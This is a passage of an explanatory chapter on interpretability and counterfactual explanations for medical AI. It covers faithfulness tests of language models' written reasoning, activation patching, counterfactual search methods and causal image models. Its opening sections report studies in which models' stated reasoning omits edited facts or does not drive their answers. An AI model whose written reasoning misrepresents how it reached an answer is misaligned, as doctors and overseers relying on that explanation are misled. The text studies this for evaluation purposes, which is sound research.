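Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a doctor may take this text as the explanation for the answer. If the reasoning is faithful, it mediates between the question and the answer, so changing it should change the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a simple test for commercial models. The investigator replaces one step at a time with a redaction mark, reruns the model, and counts the step as causal if the answer changes. The investigator also calculates separate rates for removals that make a correct answer wrong and removals that make a wrong answer correct.

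Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a broader audit of 14 language models on four sets of medical questions. They edited the models' reasoning in 17 ways, such as deleting a step, cutting off the end or replacing a decisive word. The models then continued from the edited text, and their accuracy barely changed. Asking for an answer without any written reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

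These results show that the models did not need the reasoning to reach their answers. The models may still have used the reasoning when it was intact, since the question stayed visible throughout and a model could solve it again when the reasoning was changed. The redundancy problem therefore also applies to text, because the question and the reasoning may each be enough to produce the answer.

Xu and colleagues therefore also edited the questions. They changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding, or reversed its severity, then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning didn't mention the edit and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", for example, Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended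 the same drug.

Two doctors reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually reasonable. The evidence of unfaithful reasoning therefore comes from explanations that don't mention the edit, but this omission can also be reasonable. For example, a sound explanation of how a drug works need not mention that the patient is now a woman. The mountain sickness example is more serious because the model repeated a fact that was no longer in the question. The 11 models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

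Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, made edits that should change the answer. They altered one clinical detail, such as the presence of a finding or the side of the body, in the reasoning that two medical vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, had written about radiology images. They then supplied the altered text either as outside evidence in a new prompt or where the model's own reasoning would be, leaving the model only the answer to complete.

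| Share of answers that followed the edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| In the place of the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Own-reasoning position, presence of a finding | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Own-reasoning position, left or right side | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the reasoning without changing its medical content altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models responded to the content of the edits. They were worst at following edits that swapped left and right, though this result rests on only 29 questions for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma. A model that writes "left" and answers as if it had written "right" could contribute to treatment on the wrong side of the body.

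Bhowal and colleagues conclude that both models use their stated reasoning for most of these questions. But LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged fewer than 11 words, and in one example it was just a statement that the heart appeared enlarged. Changing that statement is almost the same as changing the answer, so the model may only be staying consistent with the text before its answer. This also helps reconcile the result with the audit by Xu and colleagues, because a model can follow a conclusion inserted into its reasoning and still be able to reach its usual answer without the reasoning.

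How the text was presented had a surprisingly large effect. When Bhowal and colleagues put the same altered text in a prompt to LLaVA-Med and described it as the model's own earlier finding, only 16.0% of answers followed it. An investigator who ran only that version would have concluded that the reasoning had almost no influence.

### Changing activations inside the model

An investigator with access to the model can also change its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. This tests the computation directly, which edits to the input or the written reasoning do not. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains a common technique called activation patching. The investigator runs the model on one input and saves the activations of one component, then runs it on a second input and replaces that component's activations with the saved ones. If the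 output shifts towards the output for the first input, the component carries information that affects the answer.

An investigator could copy a model's activations for an X-ray showing an enlarged heart into its run on a normal X-ray. If copying one layer changes the answer to "enlarged", the information that decides the answer passes through that layer. Occlusion could show that the heart region matters, but not where in the network it affects the answer.

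Other experiments use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts activations into a long list of features, only some of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that individual features correspond to recognisable concepts, but the list may not contain the concept they are looking for. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) uses this method on medical vision-language models that write radiology reports. It changes one feature at a time while the model is writing and measures how the frequency of each type of clinical error changes.

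An experiment on detecting clinical hazards shows why the intervention is necessary. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a general language model, on 400 cases. The model recognised 65 hazards and missed 79. Of the autoencoder's 16,384 features, 3,695 were significantly associated with hazardous cases. Setting the 20 most strongly associated features to their average level in the recognised cases corrected none of the 79 misses, and doubling that level also had no effect.

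The associations in the activations were real, but changing the 20 associated features did not change the answers. The model may still use these features, since about 1,455 features were active for each token and the others may have outweighed the 20. Ranking internal features by association can therefore mislead an investigator in the same way as ranking patient characteristics.

Patching a whole layer had more effect. Shifting the activations in layer 22 from the pattern typical of missed hazards towards the pattern typical of recognised ones corrected 6 of the 79 misses but also made 6 of the 65 correct answers wrong. The layer therefore influences the output, but this intervention did not make the model more reliable. Like a blackened X-ray, the shifted activations may be a combination that no real patient's data would produce, so their effects may differ from those of natural changes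 in the layer.

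## Finding the smallest change that flips a prediction

The experiments described so far change the model or its input and record the effect. To find a counterfactual explanation, an algorithm instead starts with a different prediction and searches for the smallest change to the input that would produce it. For a loan applicant, the result might be "if you had asked for $2,000 less, you would have received the loan". *Imaginative Thought*, a review of research on counterfactual thinking, reports that more than several hundred algorithms generate such explanations.

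### The search as an optimisation problem

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell gave the standard formulation in 2017, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted people to be able to understand and contest automated decisions without needing to know how the software worked. For a model f, a person's record x and a desired output y′, they search for a changed record x′ that solves

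min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises a prediction far from y′, and the second penalises distance from the original record. In practice, the software raises λ step by step until the prediction is close enough to y′. To compare changes in different units, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's typical spread:

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

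MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between people's values of feature k and the middle value.

In one medical example, they trained a small neural network to predict diabetes and found that one woman would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a glucose drink had been 154.3. This is true of the network, and anyone can check it by entering the new value. But it doesn't show how the woman could change her insulin level, or whether doing so would protect her from diabetes.

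### A risk score with four entries

Suppose a clinic uses this invented score for the risk of a stroke:

score = 0.08 × age + 0.02 × systolic blood pressure + 0.6 × smoker + 0.4 × blood-pressure tablets

The last two entries are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The clinic flags every score above 8.8. A 65-year-old woman who smokes, takes the tablets and has a pressure of 150 scores 5.2 + 3.0 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 9.2. The explanation must describe a change that lowers her score by at least 0.4 points, so that she is no longer flagged.

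In this example, the typical spread is 10 years for age and 15 units for blood pressure. The median deviation of a yes-or-no feature is usually zero, and the software can't divide by zero, so it needs another rule. Here, changing a yes-or-no answer counts as a change of 1.

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Five years younger | 8.8 | 0.50 |
| No tablets | 8.8 | 1.00 |
| No smoking | 8.6 | 1.00 |
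| Pressure 20 units lower | 8.8 | 1.33 |

The smallest change that flips the prediction is being five years younger. A developer can forbid changes to age, but then stopping the tablets and stopping smoking count as equally small changes. Nothing in the formula favours the one a doctor would recommend.

The answer also depends on how the developer measures distance. If the formula squares each scaled change before adding them up, spreading the change over several features gives a smaller distance. For the same model and patient, the best solution is then to be 4.4 years younger with a pressure 2.5 units lower.

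The woman cannot learn from any of these flips how her risk of a stroke would change. As with the medication in the New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk, stopping the tablets would lower her score but probably raise her risk. A treatment can also help a patient without lowering the score. A man of 65 who smokes, has a blood pressure of 160 and takes no tablets scores 9.0. If he starts the tablets and his pressure falls to 140, the lower pressure takes 0.4 off his score, but the entry for tablets adds 0.4. The clinic still flags him at 9.0, although the treatment has helped him.

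A search for the smallest change that flips a prediction can miss causal links between features because it changes each feature as if the others would stay the same. Methods that adjust the other features in response need a causal graph.

The same problem arises with a realistic hospital model. For *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 284,302 hospital admissions to predict which ward patients would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They generated counterfactuals with CoMTE, a program that replaces as few of a patient's measurements as possible with those of other patients to bring the predicted risk below a threshold, here the 95th percentile.

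For one patient, CoMTE flipped the prediction by replacing four measurements, using lower values for heart rate, breathing rate and delivered oxygen and a higher value for blood pressure. Staff give extra oxygen to patients who cannot get enough from ordinary air, so a high oxygen setting is a good indicator of danger. Turning it down would help to lower the score but could harm the patient. CoMTE takes its replacement values from real patients, so each value is believable but not necessarily a suitable target for treatment.

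### Why images need more than a distance penalty

The formula has a different weakness for scans, where tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score. An X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 entries. Suppose a linear model gives every pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each pixel by 0.004, about one grey level out of 256, in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 50,176 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 2. If the score is in log-odds, that lowers a probability of 73% to 27%, although the two X-rays look identical.

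Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. It meets the definition of a counterfactual explanation, but a viewer learns only that the model is fragile. Most methods for images therefore add a generator, a second model trained on scans, to restrict the search to images that resemble them.

The first widely used generators were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one that generates images and one that learns to distinguish them from real ones. GANterfactual, which Silvan Mertes and colleagues published in 2022, uses a GAN with two translators, one that turns healthy images into diseased ones and one that does the reverse. Training penalizes differences between an original image and the result of translating it there and back, which encourages the first translator to preserve the patient's anatomy. Another term in the training objective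 rewards images that the classifier under study assigns to the new class. GANs can be unstable to train, and many researchers have since moved to diffusion models.

### Guided diffusion, step by step

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To train it, developers mix each clean image x with random noise ε:

z_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, so z_t goes from almost clean to pure noise. The network learns to predict ε from z_t. Rearranging the equation turns that prediction into an estimate of the clean image:

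x̂ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

A pixel with a brightness of 0.5, noise of 1.0 and ᾱ_t = 0.64 has a noisy value of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, the estimated brightness is (1.0 − 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.575, which is a little too bright. Diffusion models usually generate an image by removing the noise gradually, because a single estimate from a very noisy image is crude.

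DiME, which Guillaume Jeanneret, Loïc Simon and Frédéric Jurie introduced in 2022, uses this process to search for counterfactuals. It adds noise to the patient's image but stops before the image is entirely noise. It then removes the noise step by step, using the gradient of the classifier's output to push each step towards the desired class. The classifier was trained on clean images and does not work on noisy ones, so at every step DiME first runs the rest of the denoising process to get a clean image for it. FastDiME, a 2024 method by Nina Weng and colleagues, replaces these extra runs with the one-step estimate above. It also adds a mask, which confines the edit to the areas where the pixels have changed most and restores the original elsewhere.

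Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MedDiME*, move the search out of the pixels. An encoder first compresses a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels into a grid of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, its latent representation, which has 48 times fewer entries. The method then works as follows:

1. Add noise to the compressed image up to step 400 of 1,000.
2. Estimate the clean version in one step and give it to the classifier.
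3. Compute the gradient of a loss that combines the classifier's error with two measures of how far the image has moved from the original.
4. Mark the 20% of positions where the gradient of the classifier's error is largest (30% for chest X-rays), and widen the marked area slightly.
5. Inside this mask, remove a little noise and move against the gradient of the loss. Outside it, put back the original image with the matching amount of noise.
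6. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains, then decode the result into an image.

The loss in step 3 has the same structure as the formula of Wachter and colleagues:

L = 5 L_class + 50 L_perceptual + L_1

L_class is small when the classifier favours the new class. L_perceptual measures the difference in visual features, and L_1 the plain difference in values.

Zeng and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks using dermatology photographs. The first task turns a melanoma into a nevus (a harmless mole) or a nevus into a melanoma. The second adds or removes the ruler that dermatologists often lay beside a mole. The flip rate is the share of images that end up in the other class. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from a set of real ones, so lower is better.

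| Method | Melanoma/nevus: flip rate | Melanoma/nevus: FID | Ruler: flip rate | Ruler: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 91.8% | 62.4 | 90.1% | 55.5 |
| FastDiME | 95.3% | 36.9 | 89.9% | 41.1 |
| FastDiME-2+ | 96.1% | 38.8 | 90.8% | 47.2 |
| MaskDiME | 93.4% | 33.3 | 91.0% | 34.2 |
| MedDiME | 96.6% | 24.3 | 91.8% | 28.5 |

MedDiME's clear advantage is in image quality. Its flip rates are at most one point above the runner-up's, and FastDiME-2+ changed the pixels less in both tasks. The older methods may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers had mostly tested diffusion in pixel space at resolutions of 256 × 256 or lower. FID describes a whole collection of images, so a particular mole can look wrong to a dermatologist even when the FID is good. The evaluation did not include dermatologists' judgements.

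A high flip rate is also weak evidence of a good explanation, because adversarial noise can flip nearly every image too. For an audit, it matters more which classifier the method flips. Zeng and colleagues trained a new classifier on the compressed images to guide the search and draw the mask, so MedDiME's images explain that classifier. A hospital whose software takes ordinary pixels would have to run that software on the finished images to see whether its prediction changes too. Passing an image through the encoder and decoder also changes it slightly, even without any edit, so the finished image can differ from the original outside the mask.

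### The objection that one black box explains another

Kelly and colleagues object to generators in principle because, when a generated image flips the prediction, the viewer cannot tell whether its changes reflect the classifier, the generator's model of a typical scan, or chance in the search.

Suppose most melanomas in the generator's training data appear next to a ruler, but the classifier ignores rulers. When the generator alters an image to show a melanoma, it may darken the mole and also add a ruler. The prediction flips because of the darker mole, but a developer who sees the new ruler will suspect a shortcut. The developer can also miss a real shortcut. If the classifier relies on a faint scanner artefact that the generator never learned to reproduce, no generated image will reveal it.

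Masks reduce the first problem by limiting where the generator can change the image, but they do not control what it draws there. A developer can test whether the ruler affected a particular prediction by erasing it from the generated image and running the classifier again.

Kelly and colleagues propose to do without the generator. They start with ReX, the tool that finds a small set of pixels sufficient for a classification, and run it once on every training image that the classifier calls diseased. For a new scan that the classifier calls healthy, the procedure is:

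1. Find the diseased image closest to the scan, by the straight-line distance between their pixel values.
2. Take the pixel values in its ReX explanation, remove duplicates and sort them.
3. Choose a location on the scan. The default is the centre of that explanation, but a clinician can pick another.
4. Place a small rectangle there and move each pixel inside it one step towards the nearest value on the list.
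5. Run the classifier. If it still says "healthy", move the values further.
6. If the image gets too far from the original, start again with a larger rectangle.
7. When the classification flips, smooth the edges of the rectangle.

If no rectangle works, the method returns nothing. It makes no random choices after the ReX step, so the same scan and stored explanations always give the same result.

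The first of two tests used brain MRI slices from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, a slow-growing type of tumour, and a classifier that other researchers had trained. Kelly and colleagues used all 560 slices that the classifier labelled tumour-free, whether or not the label was correct. The second test used 277 photographs of skin lesions that another existing classifier had labelled benign. A counterfactual counted as a success only if it flipped the classification and stayed within a set distance of the original.

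The version based on complete explanations, which are both sufficient and necessary, worked best at short distances. It flipped the prediction for 85% of brain scans within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity, and for 67% of skin photographs within 0.48. GANterfactual also flipped the prediction for most brain scans, but its images were further from their originals in pixel distance than 99% of pairs of real scans are from each other. Its images were also unusually similar to one another, which suggests that the GAN had learned one crude transformation and applied it to every scan.

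The scoring rule suits the new method, which searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction, while the generators are also designed to produce a realistic image. The GAN and the diffusion model succeed more often on the skin photographs if larger changes are allowed. Both ran with default settings, and the brain data came from few patients, which makes it difficult for any method to learn what a scan looks like. The comparison also left out the masked methods, FastDiME and MedDiME, which were built to keep edits local.

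Kelly and colleagues describe their images as built from the classifier's own "causal evidence". This is true of the ReX explanations, but the counterfactual keeps only part of that evidence. ReX shows that certain pixels, in their original arrangement, are sufficient for the prediction. The new method keeps only their brightness values, sorts them, and applies them to a rectangle in another patient's scan. Any patch of unusual brightness might have changed the prediction equally well, and the experiments do not test one for comparison. The method does support the causal claim that altering the scan changes the prediction, because its last step runs the classifier on the altered scan.

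### Whether the image has to be plausible

The result can be a brain scan with a patch of altered brightness that no radiologist would call a tumour. Kelly and colleagues do not consider this a flaw. They argue that an audit tests what the classifier accepts as a tumour, so it should find small changes that produce a diagnosis despite having no medical meaning. A realistic image could hide such a change by surrounding it with convincing but irrelevant tissue.

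Adversarial noise is also a small change that can flip a prediction. Some meaningless change of this kind will flip almost any neural network's prediction, so finding one does not distinguish a dangerous classifier from an ordinary one. An implausible image has the same weakness as an image with a region blacked out, because the classifier never learned from anything like it.

A patch is more informative than noise because a person can see it, describe it and look for it elsewhere. If a bright rectangle near the edge of the brain flips the classification, the auditor can check whether real scans with a bright artefact there get more false alarms. If they do, the auditor has used an implausible image to find a real defect. If no real scan contains anything similar, the finding matters much less, unless someone might tamper with the images.

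The size of the edit can also be informative. The classifier called one slice tumour-free when it contained a tumour, and the method found a small edit that would have produced the right answer. A developer can use cases like this to see how close the classifier came to the right answer, though the edit does not explain why it missed the tumour.

The balance is different for doctors and patients, who are likely to treat the image as a picture of the disease. A generated scan in which a healthy lung gradually fills with fluid shows only what would change the classifier's answer, within the limits of what the generator can draw. But it looks like a forecast, and more realistic scans are easier to misread this way.

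### Shortcuts and skin lesions

The most useful counterfactual images so far have exposed shortcuts, and Weng and colleagues designed FastDiME to produce such images. A pacemaker on a chest X-ray strongly suggests heart disease, so a classifier may learn to detect the pacemaker instead of the disease. To test for this, a developer trains a separate classifier to recognise pacemakers and uses it to guide the diffusion model until the pacemaker disappears from the X-ray. The developer then runs the disease classifier on the original and edited images. If the predicted probability of heart disease falls from 0.9 to 0.6, removing the pacemaker lowered the prediction by 0.3.

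In this design the generator is only an image editor, so the objection raised by Kelly and colleagues largely doesn't apply. The developer decides in advance what should change and can see whether anything else did. But the method can only test shortcuts that somebody already suspects, and it needs labelled examples of each. It can also be limited to removing a feature rather than adding one. On chest X-rays, Zeng and colleagues, like Weng's team before them, tested only removal, because current diffusion models are poor at drawing a convincing pacemaker.

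In a study published in 2023, Alex DeGrave and colleagues audited five skin-lesion classifiers for errors that nobody had listed beforehand. For each classifier, they used a GAN to produce pairs of images from the same photograph, one that the classifier rated more likely to be malignant and one less likely. Dermatologists then described how the two differed. Some differences were in features that dermatologists use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others should not affect a diagnosis, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the whole photograph.

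A heatmap would probably have missed the difference in colour balance, which affects the whole image and leaves no particular region to highlight. Comparing two versions of the same photograph makes it easy to see. But the GAN could alter pigment, texture and colour together, and a pair that differs in all three does not show which of them changed the prediction, so the dermatologists' descriptions are best treated as hypotheses. A developer can test the one about colour directly by changing only the colour balance of real photographs.

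### How doctors and patients rate counterfactuals

Brown and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians to judge three kinds of explanation for the deterioration model: feature attributions from integrated gradients, counterfactuals from CoMTE, and rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the risk is high". Each participant saw all three for five synthetic patients and rated statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

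| Average response | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It helped me understand the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking of important features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions ranked first on every measure, and Brown and colleagues recommend them as the main form of explanation in clinical systems. The study design somewhat favored attributions. The last row counts how often participants revised their own list of the five most important features, and an attribution is such a list. The attribution displays also included every feature in the other two explanations, so they held at least as much information.

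All five patients were realistic high-risk cases that the model had flagged, so participants never had a reason to distrust it. The ratings therefore cannot show whether any explanation would help a nurse notice a mistake. Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see several kinds of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals.

Patients may be more receptive than physicians to counterfactual explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a November news report, describes a study that used clinical scenarios. Physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning.

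A counterfactual explanation is especially easy to mistake for a statement about what would help the patient, probably because "your result would have been different if…" is phrased like advice.

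## Counterfactual images built on a causal graph

A structural causal model uses a scan, the patient's recorded characteristics and a causal graph to estimate how the scan would have looked if, for example, the patient had been 20 years younger. The searches in the previous section instead look for an image that changes a classifier's prediction. Because the causal model's estimate is about the patient's body, it depends on medical assumptions that those searches do not need.

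### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps. An invented example uses the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities at the centre of the brain, which enlarge as the surrounding tissue shrinks with age. Suppose their volume in millilitres is

V = 0.5 × age − 5 + U

Each person has their own value of U, which stands for everything else that makes their ventricles larger or smaller than another person's. U averages zero at every age. A 70-year-old has a ventricular volume of 36 ml, and a doctor asks what the volume would be if the patient were 50.

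1. Abduction works out the personal term from the observed volume. Since 36 = 35 − 5 + U, U is 6.
2. Action sets the age to 50, written do(age = 50), and leaves the personal term alone.
3. Prediction puts both values into the equation: 25 − 5 + 6 = 26 ml.

If an intervention made everyone 50, the average volume would be 20 ml, because the personal terms cancel out. This patient's counterfactual volume is 6 ml higher because their ventricles are large for their age.

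In a larger graph, changing one variable can change others. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a graph for brain MRI in which age, sex and the gene variant ApoE-ε4 affect brain volume, and age and brain volume affect the ventricles. All five characteristics affect the scan. Setting a new age in this graph changes brain volume, and both changes affect the ventricles. Setting brain volume directly also changes the ventricles but leaves age, sex and the gene variant unchanged.

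### From one number to a whole scan

Because nobody can write down an equation that turns a patient's age into tens of thousands of pixels, Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) trained neural networks to replace the equations in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*. The hardest step is abduction, in which the network has to recover the personal term from the scan. For an image, this term is a long list of numbers that describes everything the graph leaves out, such as the folds of the patient's brain.

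Pawlowski and colleagues used normalising flows for single quantities such as ventricle volume. A normalising flow is a network made only of reversible steps, so it can turn random noise into realistic values and turn any observed value back into the noise that would have produced it. The ventricle equation is a very simple flow, since subtracting (0.5 × age − 5) from the volume recovers the personal term.

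Flows need a lot of computing power for large images, so Pawlowski and colleagues used a variational autoencoder for the scan itself. Its encoder compresses the scan into a short code z, and its decoder turns the code and the patient's characteristics into a predicted image μ. The prediction is blurry, so the method keeps the difference between the scan and the prediction as part of the personal term. In the version they used, the counterfactual scan is

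new scan = old scan + μ(z, new characteristics) − μ(z, old characteristics)

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.62, and the decoder's prediction for it falls from 0.60 to 0.45 when the age changes. The new brightness is 0.47, which is the new prediction plus the 0.02 that the decoder originally missed. Keeping this difference preserves fine detail.

Pawlowski and colleagues applied this method to brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, with age, sex, brain volume and ventricle volume in the graph. When they raised a person's age, the counterfactual image showed a smaller brain and slightly larger ventricles, with the same pattern of folds.

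In *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023), De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues produced much sharper images with a hierarchical autoencoder, which stores a scan in several layers of code instead of one. They extended the brain graph with the type of MRI sequence and a direct arrow from sex to the image. They also built a graph for chest X-rays in which age affects whether the patient has a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and age, sex, race and effusion all affect the image.

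A decoder can ignore the new characteristics and reproduce the old image from that image's code. To prevent this, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained separate networks to predict each characteristic from an image. They then adjusted the image generator until these networks predicted the requested values from its counterfactuals.

Diffusion models offer another route because some can run in both directions. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) perform abduction by turning the scan into noise step by step, given the patient's true characteristics. They then make the prediction by removing the noise, given the new characteristics. The noise preserves the image's layout but can lose higher-level traits, so in semantic abduction an encoder also summarises the original scan in a code that stays fixed throughout.

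Rasal and colleagues can also strengthen the requested change. At each step, the model estimates the noise once with the new characteristics and once without them, and multiplies the difference by a number ω greater than 1:

ε = ε_without + ω (ε_with − ε_without)

In photographs of faces, a higher ω made the requested change more reliable but preserved the person less well. The medical test used mammograms with triangular and circular skin markers, which earlier researchers had identified as shortcuts in cancer classifiers. The graph has arrows to the image from breast density, cancer and both markers. Setting the markers to "absent" removed 95% of the triangles and 92% of the circles.

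All these models need many labelled scans, which most hospitals lack. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts a generator already trained on a large collection of images. The resulting model, RadCF, uses flow matching, in which a network learns the direction and speed at which noise should move to become an image. RadCF performs abduction by following this path backwards, from the image to noise.

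When Xing and colleagues moved a generator from one American X-ray collection to another, 5% of the new images were enough for it to change the view of an X-ray successfully in 99.3% of cases. A model trained from scratch on the same images managed 68.4%. The view depends on the patient's position, and one of their graphs shows why it matters:

age → effusion → view, and {age, sex, effusion, view} → image

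Patients with severe effusions often cannot stand, so staff X-ray them lying down. In this graph, removing a patient's effusion can also change the view, because a healthier patient might have stood for the X-ray. To see only the effect of the effusion, an investigator has to hold the view fixed.

### Four measures of quality

Nobody can scan the patient as they would have been, so researchers test for properties that any correct counterfactual must have. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derived three measures from Pearl's axioms, and other researchers later added realism:

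- Composition: if the investigator changes nothing, the model returns the original scan.
- Reversibility: if the investigator changes a characteristic and then changes it back, the model returns the original scan.
- Effectiveness: the new image shows the requested characteristic, according to a network trained to recognise it. Other characteristics should stay the same unless the graph says they respond.
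- Realism: the generated images as a group resemble real scans.

Xing and colleagues used all four to compare RadCF with three earlier designs. The table shows the results for adding or removing an effusion. Lower is better in the last three columns.

| Method | Effusion as requested | Sex unchanged | Composition error | Reversibility error | Realism error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 99.1% | 77.1% | 0.045 | 0.246 | 12.82 |
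| Diffusion | 33.8% | 97.7% | 0.032 | 0.058 | 1.61 |
| Flow on full images | 49.7% | 97.7% | 0.011 | 0.034 | 1.24 |
| RadCF | 65.9% | 96.8% | 0.017 | 0.039 | 0.83 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that RadCF has the best overall balance, but about a third of its effusion edits failed. The hierarchical autoencoder almost always made the requested change, but the sex predictor misclassified nearly a quarter of the resulting images. The diffusion model scored well on preservation partly because its failed edits barely changed the image.

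Measured effectiveness also depends on the networks used to measure it. In the 2023 chest X-ray experiments, adjusting the generator raised the AUC for recognising a requested effusion from 0.72 to 0.98. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe using the same predictors to adjust the generator and to score its images, so part of this improvement came from that overlap. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) reports an AUC of only 0.94 for real X-rays. Generated effusions that are easier to recognise than real ones may be exaggerated.

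None of the four measures compares a counterfactual with the truth, so a model can score well and still be wrong about the patient. Vishnubhatla and colleagues trained a face generator that often gave nearly the same output for different people. The outputs showed the requested trait and were about as far from the originals as a good counterfactual would be, so the scores did not reveal the problem.

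A method can also do better on one measure and worse on another. Using brain scans from a study of Alzheimer's disease, Vishnubhatla and colleagues asked two methods to enlarge the ventricles to the 95th percentile. The method that turns each scan into noise and back produced 82% of the requested increase, while the one that edits the scan directly produced 47%. When they restored the original volume, the direct method came much closer to the original scan, with an error of 0.05 against 0.43. Neither result shows which method better predicts how a patient's brain would have looked with larger ventricles.

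A later scan of the same person is the closest available check on a counterfactual image. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest using one as an approximate counterfactual for age, provided the graph is correct. In the invented example, the model predicts 38.5 ml at age 75. If a scan at 75 shows 45 ml, the model may be wrong, or the patient may have developed a disease in the meantime. This check is impossible for sex, and it cannot show how an earlier scan would have looked without a disease that was already present.

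### Two models, one set of scans

The deeper problem is identifiability. A counterfactual is identifiable if every model that satisfies the stated assumptions and fits the data gives the same answer. Without further assumptions, even the counterfactual in the simple ventricle example is not identifiable.

Call the original equation model A. Model B is the same from age 60 upwards, but below 60 the personal term has the opposite sign:

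V = 0.5 × age − 5 − U

If positive and negative personal terms of the same size are equally common, the two models predict the same distribution of volumes at every age, but they make different predictions for the patient.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average volume at 50 | 20 ml | 20 ml |
| Average volume at 70 | 30 ml | 30 ml |
| This patient at 70 | 36 ml | 36 ml |
| This patient if aged 50 | 26 ml | 14 ml |
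| This patient after a change back to 70 | 36 ml | 36 ml |

Scanning more people, each at one age, cannot distinguish the models. Even assigning ages at random would not help, because the experiment would show only the spread of volumes in each age group. Both models also pass the tests of composition and reversibility. Volumes of 26 ml and 14 ml are equally common at age 50, so tests of effectiveness and realism would not distinguish them either.

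As Vishnubhatla and colleagues explain, the data show the distribution of outcomes for each combination of causes, but not which personal term belongs to which outcome. For a single quantity, researchers usually solve this by assuming monotonicity, meaning that a higher personal term always gives a higher volume. This rules out model B. A patient whose ventricles are larger than those of 90% of 70-year-olds would then also have been in the top tenth of 50-year-olds at age 50.

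The monotonicity assumption can be medically wrong. If the patient's ventricles grew because of dementia that began at 65, they may have been an ordinary size at 50. The assumption still gives an exact answer of 26 ml, and the doctor can't tell from the data that this answer may be wrong.

Monotonicity also has no clear meaning for an image, since thousands of pixels have no single order from low to high. Even a reversible network can leave a patient's counterfactual image undetermined. Random noise in many dimensions can have the same distribution after a rotation, so a model could rotate the noise differently for each age. At each age, it would generate the same collection of images as a model that didn't rotate the noise, but it would match different images to the same patient.

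In their 2025 paper, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues show how to restore a unique answer. They require the model to turn noise into images with the smallest possible average squared movement, a condition known as optimal transport. If the noise has a given distribution, is independent of the patient's characteristics, and meets some technical conditions, only one such mapping f exists. For fixed characteristics, it satisfies a version of monotonicity for many dimensions:

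(f(u₁) − f(u₂)) · (u₁ − u₂) ≥ 0

This means that when the noise moves in some direction, the image never moves against it.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on points on ellipses, where they could calculate every true counterfactual. Its average error was 0.76%, compared with 607% for an earlier flow method. A flow-matching model without the optimal transport condition had an error of 2.3%, so most of the improvement did not come from that condition.

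The theorem's answer is unique because the theorem assumes a rule that excludes other models, but the human body may not follow that rule. The true distribution of the noise is also usually unknown, and current methods only approximate optimal transport for large images. On chest X-rays, the new flows generally scored better than the 2023 method, but De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn that such scores are not evidence of causal validity.

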